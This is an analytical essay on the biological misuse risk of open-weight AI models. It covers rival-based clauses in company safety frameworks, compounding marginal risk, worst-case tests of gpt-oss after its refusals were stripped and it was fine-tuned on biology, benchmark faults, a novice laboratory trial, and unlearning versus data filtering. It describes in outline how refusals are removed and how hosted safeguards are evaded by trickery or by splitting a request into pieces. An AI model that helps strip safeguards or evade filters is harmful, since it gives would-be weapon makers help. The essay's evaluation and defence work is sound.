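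Years without an attack are much weaker evidence that a capability is harmless if safeguards were in place during those years. Suppose a capability is equally likely to be harmless, meaning it never leads to an attack, or dangerous, meaning it would lead to an attack in 20 per cent of years without safeguards. Safeguards that prevent nine-tenths of these attacks reduce the yearly chance of an attack from a dangerous capability to 2 per cent. After five years without an attack, the probability that the capability is harmless rises from 50 per cent to about 75 per cent if there were no safeguards, but only to about 52.5 per cent if there were.

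Experience with open-weight models is more useful here, because a provider's filters can't explain what people did with private copies. But most of that experience is with weaker models. Kimi K3's weights had been public for only a few months by the end of 2026, few people could run them, and an attack could take longer than that to prepare. Failed attempts on private machines may also never be discovered. This record offers some reassurance about releasing a small model no more capable than ones that have circulated for years, but very little about releasing a model that matches today's most capable hosted models.

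A developer also can't consistently treat a hosted model as freely available to argue that a release adds no risk, and then cite the hosted model's uneventful history as evidence about unguarded use. If the hosted model's safeguards are strong, the first argument fails because misusers can't freely use the model. Even if the safeguards are weak, the developer still needs evidence that misusers got past them before the history can show anything about unguarded use.

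### Learning from abuse of hosted models

A developer who has published weights can't see what people do with them. Tse and colleagues suggest studying the abuse that providers detect on comparable hosted models to infer how people may be misusing downloaded ones. They also suggest watching modified copies on public platforms and sharing early warnings. They claim only that these indirect methods can reveal types of misuse, not that they restore the developer's view.

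In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some users split work among models, route traffic through relays, or ask for deliberately vague descriptions of toxins. A developer about to publish weights could use those cases to decide what to test. Hosted models usually reach a capability first, so their abuse records can give some months' notice of what people will try once an open model catches up.

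Hosted records are much less reliable for estimating how much misuse there is, or who is responsible, because the people most able to cause harm are also the most able to leave hosted services. Suppose 20 of 100 misusers are sophisticated and 80 are opportunists, and that 5 of the sophisticated ones and 70 of the opportunists use hosted models. One in fifteen of the misusers in the providers' records would be sophisticated, when the true share is one in five.

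A fall in abuse on hosted models after a large open release is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that fewer people are attempting misuse or that they have downloaded the new model. A developer that relies on these records also depends on competitors to keep looking for abuse, pay for that work, and publish what they find. This free riding is fairly harmless, since other companies can still use the same warnings. It becomes less harmless if the release draws misusers away from the hosted models where monitoring produces those warnings.

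### Company clauses about weaker competitors

In the cases so far, the developer has relied on other companies being careful or on their models being available. A company can also treat a competitor's carelessness as a reason to be less careful itself. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) looked for this reasoning in safety frameworks, the public documents in which developers describe which capabilities would be dangerous and how they would respond. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

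Several companies have since revised their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) includes every public version from twelve developers, so readers can see which of the clauses GovAI reviewed come from a version the company has since replaced.

| Company | What the company wrote, as of October 2025 | Latest framework in Zhu's September 2026 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Version 3.4, July 2026, after a complete rewrite |
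| OpenAI | It could adjust safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable ones | Unchanged since April 2025, apart from typographical corrections |
| Google DeepMind | It could adjust security if its model was not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Meta | A model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | New framework, April 2026 |
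| Microsoft | It considered what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | Revised February 2026 |
| Amazon | It looked for help beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search | Unchanged since February 2025 |

These clauses differ a lot in strength. Amazon's belongs on the list only if "existing tools" includes rival models, which Williams and colleagues think is possible but not certain. Microsoft lists a factor to consider, while OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly allow themselves to act.

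Meta's old test had the most permissive logic. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would count as critical, because a catastrophe could still happen with the other. Meta also narrowed its framework in March 2025 by replacing the file without changing the version number. According to Zhu, the new file dropped the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the frontier. The framework that replaced it in April 2026 changed the response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

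Google DeepMind gave a reason consistent with the weakest-link account of safety, saying that some protections reduce risk for society only if all the relevant organisations provide a similar level of protection. GovAI traces DeepMind's competitor provisions to version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, whereas Zhu finds none before version 3.0 that September. They are probably counting different sentences as competitor provisions. In version 2.0, DeepMind said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in version 3.0 but, on Zhu's reading, began to let comparisons with competitors inform deployment decisions.

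OpenAI attached the most conditions. Under the marginal risk section of its *Preparedness Framework*, before lowering its safeguards in response to another developer's system, the company must rigorously confirm that the system exists, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. OpenAI still applies the framework, and in August 2026 it used the framework's cyber threshold to judge its forthcoming Astra model in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

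OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer restrains it less when that developer has published weights. If users can remove all of the open model's safeguards, almost any filter on a hosted model is more protective. OpenAI would still have to satisfy itself that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, and that condition would provide most of the restraint.

### What Anthropic changed

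Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government authorities. The October 2024 version broadened this to the clause in the table. The company reasoned that if someone else had already created the danger, its own contribution would be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

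In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

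Anthropic's plan for known biological weapons is firmer than the wording GovAI reviewed. If a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such a weapon, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its present protections, which include filters, vetted access and monitoring. It expects to do this regardless of what other companies do. For novel weapons, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

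Above that floor, Anthropic's commitments now depend more on its competitors. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, but promises to stay in line with them where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Version 3.0, as quoted by Zhu, included a promise to delay a "highly capable" model until there was a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while Anthropic believed it had a significant lead. "Highly capable" here refers to AI that can automate research, not to biological help as such. The promise replaced an earlier commitment to pause training if security fell short, regardless of who was ahead.

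People disagree about how large a change this was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the post called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", since the old text had read as a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That seems fair as long as outsiders can tell which promises are left, including the floor, which matters most for biology.

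### What a company would have to know

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that lowers its safeguards because of a competitor must judge that the competitor's model has crossed the relevant danger threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. If the company had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right about each judgement, it would be right about all three only 51 per cent of the time.

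Companies struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 showed. For a rival's model, they may have to depend on published test results that use different methods or make the model look better than it is. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and two different techniques may work equally well. The likely mistakes also favor the company making the comparison, which can justify spending less on its own safeguards if it overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates a rival's safeguards.

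Open-weight releases remove some of this uncertainty because rivals can test them directly. A competitor could therefore cite them more credibly than other releases when lowering its own safeguards, and developers should count that response among the effects of publishing weights.

The judgement about total risk remains difficult even with perfect information about the other model. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which misuse risk would stay the same when a company drops its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival:

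| Condition | Why it might fail | GovAI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actors know about the rival's risky model | They may not realise that a model able to help them already exists | Questionable |
| They can switch to it easily | It may need more computing power or technical work, especially if it is an open-weight model | Questionable |
| Using both models together gives them no extra help | Each model may be good at something the other is not | Unlikely to hold |

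The previous section covered the first two conditions, under which safeguards kept working against people who didn't know about an unguarded model or couldn't run it. The third applies when, for example, a project needs help both with planning and with interpreting laboratory results, and each of two models is good at only one of these. With only the planning model unguarded, the project may remain stuck. Removing the other model's safeguards could then make it possible to finish, even though the two models have the same average score and the company that went second could claim to have matched its rival.

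The table's conditions leave out detection. As the previous section described, one blocked request led Anthropic to a whole network of accounts. A company that stops monitoring because a rival model lacks safeguards may miss such discoveries, including warnings about people who use both models. The rival's lack of safeguards is therefore a stronger reason to drop a filter on information anybody can find than to drop the monitoring behind it.

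### How small increases add up

Even if every company assessed its rivals perfectly, the comparison could still lead somewhere dangerous. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 10 per cent to the risk from the most dangerous model already available. Each release becomes the new baseline for the next. If every developer uses its full allowance, the risk after n releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original:

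| Releases | Total risk, compared with the start | Added risk reported for the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 times | 10 per cent |
| 4 | 1.46 times | 10 per cent |
| 8 | 2.14 times | 10 per cent |
| 12 | 3.14 times | 10 per cent |
| 24 | 9.85 times | 10 per cent |

Six developers releasing two models each in a year would make twelve releases without breaking the rule, and the developer of the last could truthfully report the same modest increase as the developer of the first. If the rule had allowed each release to add 10 per cent of the original risk, the total after twelve would have been 2.2 times the original, so the moving baseline accounts for about a third of the final figure.

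The rule also allows developers to add a large risk in small steps. A developer whose new model adds 77 per cent to the existing risk would fail, but could reach the same level by releasing six intermediate versions. Measurement error makes this problem worse. If tests cannot distinguish models that differ by less than 20 per cent, twelve releases in a row could each pass as "no more dangerous than what exists" while total risk rose almost ninefold.

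This is the main worry in Alaga and Chen's paper, and several other writers raise it under different names. Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic and report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". They also describe a faster version, in which one company's careless release leads many others to lower their safeguards at the same time.

The arithmetic is a warning about a rule, not a forecast. Developers may not use their full allowance, some releases add no biological risk, and better defences elsewhere could lower the total. How much a threefold increase matters also depends on the starting point. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 would rise to about one in 3,200, and a chance of one in 100 to about one in 32.

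Open weights make an increase in the baseline harder to reverse, because the provider can't bring it back down by repairing or withdrawing the model, as it could with a hosted one.

### The case for comparing with competitors anyway

If every serious misuser has already moved to an equally capable model without safeguards, a company's filter on its hosted model costs money and blocks some vaccine researchers for almost no benefit. Williams and colleagues accept that scaling back safeguards seems intuitively reasonable in that case. They note that companies may also be motivated by fear of losing ground to competitors, though no company states this in its framework.

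Other fields make similar comparisons. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. In biosecurity, people sometimes accept that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already do. But both fields are closely regulated, and the transport principle compares a new system with the state of the art, not with the worst operator. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

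Asbestos cases offer a legal comparison. Suppose a worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, each with a different owner, and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the fatal disease. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other four mines. Accepting this defence from all five would leave nobody responsible, and courts in some jurisdictions would hold each owner liable. Developers of equally dangerous models could be in the same position.

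The argument that loosening a safeguard adds little risk is strongest for a particular safeguard at a particular time, when there is good evidence that misusers have already gone elsewhere. It is much weaker as a standing policy, because other companies can see the policy and respond to it. The first company to loosen a safeguard may add very little risk directly, but it also gives the next company a second example to cite. A developer that claims its decision adds little risk should include the effect on those later decisions.

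### Fixed baselines, public notice and caps

One remedy is a fixed baseline, which Anthropic already uses for novel biological weapons. The company asks whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would have to recruit if it had access only to the best AI models of 2023. Under this test, a competitor's release in 2026 doesn't make Anthropic's next model look safer.

A fixed baseline will get harder to measure as AI becomes part of ordinary scientific work, because it requires a comparison group that works as people did in 2023. Eventually every capable model may exceed the baseline, including some whose release would change nothing. Developers should publish both comparisons. In the example above, the twelfth developer would report that its model adds 10 per cent to the risk from the worst available model and that total risk has more than tripled since the start.

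Companies can also drop a fixed baseline when they revise their thresholds. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research in terms of progress substantially faster than "2020–2024 rates", and gave a doubling as an example. Zhu found that the next version referred only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had sharpened its definitions. A baseline for biological risk could lose its date just as easily.

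Public notice would let others challenge a company's reasoning before several more companies copy it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors behind their assessments. OpenAI has promised to announce any reduction under its marginal-risk clause. Voluntary notices tend to be incomplete, though. Zhu compared eight framework revisions with the companies' own accounts and found that readers could not properly identify 64 per cent of the material changes. The figure was 70 per cent for changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent for those that strengthened one. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

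A company that announces which rival model gives dangerous biological help, and how weak that model's safeguards are, also tells misusers where to find that help. It would help if the company published its decision and the baseline but gave the detailed evidence privately to a government body or an independent reviewer.

Even with a fixed baseline and public notice, total risk can keep rising unless someone sets a cap. If the cap were twice the starting risk, seven releases that each raised the risk by 10 per cent would bring the total to 1.95 times the starting level, and an eighth would exceed the cap. Its developer could object that seven competitors had been allowed the same increase. The objection has some merit, because a cap favours whoever releases first, but accepting it would mean having no cap. A yearly allowance shared among developers might be fairer, and it would remove the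 advantage of splitting one large increase into several small ones.

Setting a cap requires estimating absolute risk, which Williams and colleagues regard as much harder to measure than a difference between two models. Regulators might have to use rougher evidence, such as whether novices with the best model without safeguards can complete tasks they previously could not. Tse and colleagues add that the acceptable level of risk depends on how well society can cope with the danger, so better screening of DNA orders or faster detection of outbreaks could justify a higher limit. They ask developers to review periodically whether accumulated gains in capability have changed the right threshold for release. Alaga and Chen also advise developers to prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

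A company can report where it stands relative to a cap on added risk, but it can't hold other developers to one. Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were adequate. Until such oversight exists, a developer who publishes weights may be using up a shared risk allowance that nobody has agreed on, and later developers will treat the resulting level of risk as their baseline.

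## Measuring the biological help a model gives without its safeguards

A developer comparing a release with a baseline, or a government capping total risk, first has to know how much the model could help a misuser. Testing the version the developer plans to publish doesn't show this for an open-weight model, because misusers can change it. Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticised this practice because it covers only the released version.

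OpenAI's own results show how badly refusal rates can mislead. Its open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a written test about planning biological attacks because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed its refusals and gave it more training in biology, it scored above human experts. The first score measured only the refusals, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

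### Choosing an attacker and a budget

A worst-case test has to assume a limit on the attacker's resources, because someone with unlimited money could train a dangerous model without using anyone else's weights. The reviewer therefore decides who the attacker is and how much they can spend, then tests the version of the model that this attacker could obtain.

| Version tested | Who could have it | What the test measures |
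|---|---|---|
| As released | Anyone who downloads it | The help it gives by default |
| Refusals removed | Someone with modest technical skill, or anyone who finds a copy that such a person has posted | What the model already knows and can work out |
| Refusals removed, with more training in biology | A well-funded group with AI expertise | How far somebody could push its abilities |

Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker in the last row was a group with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and computing time worth at least a million dollars. They also assumed that this group could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. A laboratory that could would gain much less from the release.

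A novice with a free copy of the model may gain more from it than a group with a million dollars, because the group could also hire a virologist, which the novice can't afford to do. A reviewer who tests only the most expensive attack may find that the model scores high and still not know which people the release would help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) attempts to classify attackers for this kind of review.

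The reviewer also has to choose what kind of help to look for. Steph Guerra distinguished three kinds in a podcast from RAND (2026). A model might lower the barriers to acquiring a known weapon, help someone get around controls on materials, or help design an agent that does not exist in nature. A model could be good at one and poor at the others, so a single score for biological knowledge may hide the ability that matters.

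### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, remains the most detailed early example of a developer attacking its own open-weight model before release. The researchers made one version that refused almost nothing and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained a version further on biology and taught it to use a web browser more effectively. They described the methods only in outline and did not release either version's weights.

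They compared the result with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse. This version of o3 represented the help someone might get from the hosted model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful project into questions that look harmless. Because the comparison leaves out any protection o3's safeguards provide, it makes an open release look less risky.

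| Test | What it covers | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that scientists rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Planning a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
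| TroubleshootingBench | Why an experiment went wrong | Worse | Clearly better than all the competitors tested |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well on these as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. gpt-oss remained worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols, even after extra training aimed at this weakness.

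OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results. OpenAI first assessed whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the company's "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach this threshold, even after training with some of the best methods in the field. OpenAI then assessed whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

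The first conclusion left little room for error, because a modified model at about o3's level was not far below the High threshold. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, but it was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The second conclusion was based on comparing gpt-oss without a browser to unmodified open-weight models. With a browser and extra training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the group.

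That lead is partly an artefact of the study, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same training. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which could have made its release seem unjustified when it was not. Training every model in the same way would make the comparison fair, but the study would become more expensive with each rival added.

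Other errors could have led OpenAI to conclude wrongly that gpt-oss was below the threshold. The researchers found that asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve the results, but nobody can try every method. People also keep finding better ways to use a model long after its release. An attacker in 2027 could combine the 2025 weights with newer data and software. A worst-case estimate covers only the methods available at the time, so a developer should leave a margin between the measured result and the threshold. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and SecureBio's tests only partly made up for that conflict of interest.

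By 2026, other developers were using gpt-oss as a baseline for their own releases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that Meta's coding model performed at or below the level of gpt-oss and two other open-weight models on biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam with twelve models, including gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 but none of the three open-weight models that OpenAI had compared with gpt-oss. Beam's developers concluded that their model would have only a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons.

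OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little was thus specific to August 2025. Its method is useful for longer, but few developers seem to have adopted anything as thorough. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights. It also reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family was evaluated with all four approaches, and most with none.

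### Evaluations of stronger open models

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, shows how far open-weight models have advanced since then. When the non-profit SaferAI tested it on biology and cyber tasks, it trailed two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by just a few months, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch's report of the evaluation. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or dual-use (serving both medicine and weapons) biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

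For those tasks, the first two rows of the table of attackers have the same result, because an opportunist would not need to remove refusals or look for a modified copy. But a model that refuses nothing may not be capable, and counting refusals can make a weak model look dangerous as easily as it can make a strong one look safe.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models used for reference. This may be consistent with SaferAI's finding that the model blocked none, since the result depends on which questions the testers choose. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick with clever prompts than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but noted that people who run their own copies can still get around the safeguards in other ways.

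CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Hosted models from the months that followed are at or near the capability levels that worry their developers. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a new refusal test, summarises the companies' ratings. OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic applies protections to Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. The model does not cross Anthropic's threshold for helping experts with novel ones. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert level but not the critical level.

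If SaferAI is right that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind GPT-5.5, the next open-weight models may reach the level at which OpenAI requires its High safeguards. SaferAI's comparison doesn't show that GLM-5.2 has reached that level, and a gap in months is hard to convert into an amount of help. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026), Guerra said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

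The study by Guerra's team suggests the same, but outsiders can draw only rough conclusions from it because her October interview with RAND did not name the models, the tests or the cost. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss supports her claim that refusals are easy to remove. Her comparison with frontier models is harder to assess without knowing how difficult the tests were.

### How test scores mislead

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in these benchmarks are now too easy to be useful to evaluators. Models' recent gains have been concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are also the ones researchers consider relevant to real risks.

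An average score can hide those gains. On a test with 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, an older model might answer all the easy questions and 5 of the hard ones, scoring 85. A newer model might answer all the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones, scoring 95. A developer could describe the two as similar, although the newer model answered three times as many of the hard questions, which are the only ones that still distinguish the models. Reporting the score on the hard questions separately would make the difference clear.

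Other faults distort the comparison between a new model and its rivals. Added risk is the difference between two scores, so the same fault can make that risk look smaller or larger than it is, depending on which score it affects.

| Fault | If it affects the new model | If it affects the comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| The grader counts refusals as wrong answers | Falsely clears | Falsely condemns |
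| The scoring program can't read some correct answers | Falsely clears | Falsely condemns |
| The testers provide no tools or extra training | Falsely clears | Falsely condemns |
| The model saw the test questions in training | Falsely condemns | Falsely clears |

Most of these faults have turned up in practice. In the evaluation of Meta's coding model, a gpt-oss model used for comparison refused 3 to 4 per cent of the questions on two biology tests, probably too few to matter. Beam's developers noticed that some models copied a dollar sign into their answers, which made the scoring program treat clear choices as missing. They corrected this before scoring, since otherwise those models could have appeared to know less biology than they did.

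*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that test questions that resemble the training data can inflate scores, and that developers can tune a model to do well on a benchmark without improving the underlying ability. Errors in automated grading can also push scores up or down. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried a program that marks long written answers and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

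A fault that affects every model equally may cancel out in a comparison, but it still distorts an estimate of total risk. Beam's developers asked thirteen models each knowledge question once, without tools. This could rank the models fairly but still understate what they can do as agents, which use software to carry out tasks in several steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on biological work such as designing DNA fragments and controlling laboratory robots. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can take the first steps in using specialised biological software. This could lower the expertise a person needs to use such software, but the researchers say testers still need to examine what agents can design with it.

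Even a perfect score on a fair test doesn't show whether a person could use the model's help. Accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance at a laboratory bench, according to the same 2026 review. Researchers therefore have to observe people trying to use the model's help.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

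Hong and colleagues gave participants five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and gave participants goals but no instructions. The main result depended on a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. This makes the trial relevant to open weights, although the models had not had the kind of further training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

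Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Because so few people finished, the results are compatible with a success rate in the AI group anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 6 per cent of the time. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

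Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 per cent of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that 14 per cent could complete it with AI, with a plausible range from about 7 to 26 per cent. The researchers estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all.

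The same statistical model estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial therefore doesn't support multiplying the 1.4 across three tasks to conclude that AI nearly triples this chance. The researchers also chose this statistical analysis after the trial had ended, because the main results were too sparse, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

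### Why the trial doesn't rule out a large effect

Hong and colleagues designed the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence, but the tasks proved much harder. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12 per cent of the AI group finishing. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about one time in four. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the doubling.

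The participants also got less out of the models than an expert might have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling looks like. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not recognise such mistakes.

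Some of these obstacles may already be smaller. Hong and colleagues mention newer biological AI systems that make far fewer errors with sequences, and they expect people to become better at using AI. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as level with a hosted model released months after the trial ended, so people can now download a model that is probably stronger overall than any the participants had.

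Other features of the trial could make real attacks look easier than they are. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not make participants combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to set up a laboratory, get the materials, and complete the whole project without being noticed. These features raise the chance of success for both groups, but they don't necessarily exaggerate the benefit of AI. If AI is especially useful for finding suppliers or planning a laboratory, the trial left out the stages where it would have helped most.

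Such results can quickly go out of date. In 2024, RAND reported that the language models of the day did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. The study looked at planning, not laboratory work, and its conclusion covered only "the existing generation" of models. A developer who cites this study, or the 2025 trial, in support of a new release has to explain why the new model would give no more help than the old ones.

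### Putting scores and trials together

Tests of models and trials with people are suited to supporting different conclusions. If a modified model still can't explain why an experiment failed, even with tools and extra training, a novice is unlikely to get the explanation from it. Poor results on a thorough worst-case test are therefore a fairly strong reason to judge a model safe, at least against the attacks known at the time. High scores are a weaker reason to judge a model dangerous, because the leading models were already beating experts on biology tests when trial participants used them, yet the benefit to participants' laboratory work was modest and uncertain.

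However, finding that a model gives the average novice little help is a weak reason to clear it, because an attack needs only a few people to succeed. Suppose the most able tenth of novices have a 40 per cent chance of completing the core sequence and the rest have about 3 per cent, so that 6.6 per cent succeed overall. If AI doubled the chances of only the able tenth, the overall rate would rise to 10.6 per cent, and a trial of 153 people would probably miss the difference. Such a trial would also provide little evidence about trained scientists, who made up all five of the cases that Anthropic disclosed.

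Reviewers could reduce this uncertainty by running trials on models whose abilities open-weight developers have not yet matched. Hong and colleagues in effect did this by testing the best hosted models of mid-2025 with their filters off. But they published their results almost eight months after the first session. Open-weight models catch up so quickly that, even if a trial begins on the day a hosted model comes out, people may be able to download an equivalent model before the results are published.

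## Building safeguards that remain in the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer rely on filters, monitor accounts or withdraw the model, but still decides what the model learns before release. Safeguards built in during training are therefore the developer's contribution to the shared defence. Their value depends on their tamper resistance, or how much effort, data and computing it takes to undo them.

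### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. In *unlearning*, a developer trains a finished model further to make it worse at a chosen topic, which tends to make the knowledge harder to retrieve without erasing it. In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous material before training begins, so the model never learns from it.

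Unlearning can appear to remove an ability that further training quickly restores. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A widely used unlearning method at first made a model much worse at predicting medical text than data filtering did. When they trained the models further on medical articles, the unlearned model regained most of its ability almost at once, while the filtered models improved more gradually.

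Unlearning can even be undone by accident. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. Its effect quickly wore off when they trained the model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. A hospital that trained such a model further on its own records could remove the safeguard without knowing it was there. The same extra training did not change the hazardous-biology scores of models trained on filtered data.

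A little training can reverse unlearning, probably because unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and only disrupts the model's access to it. If the material was instead filtered out of the training data, further training has to teach the model the subject itself. Somebody must find the missing material, recognise what is useful in it, and pay for the computing.

### The filtering procedure in *Deep Ignorance*

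O'Brien's team, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted to know how well filtering would work for biology. They chose a target they could study safely, which was knowledge close to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, as measured by a public set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A language model read 24,453 scientific documents on the target topics and drew up a list of key terms.
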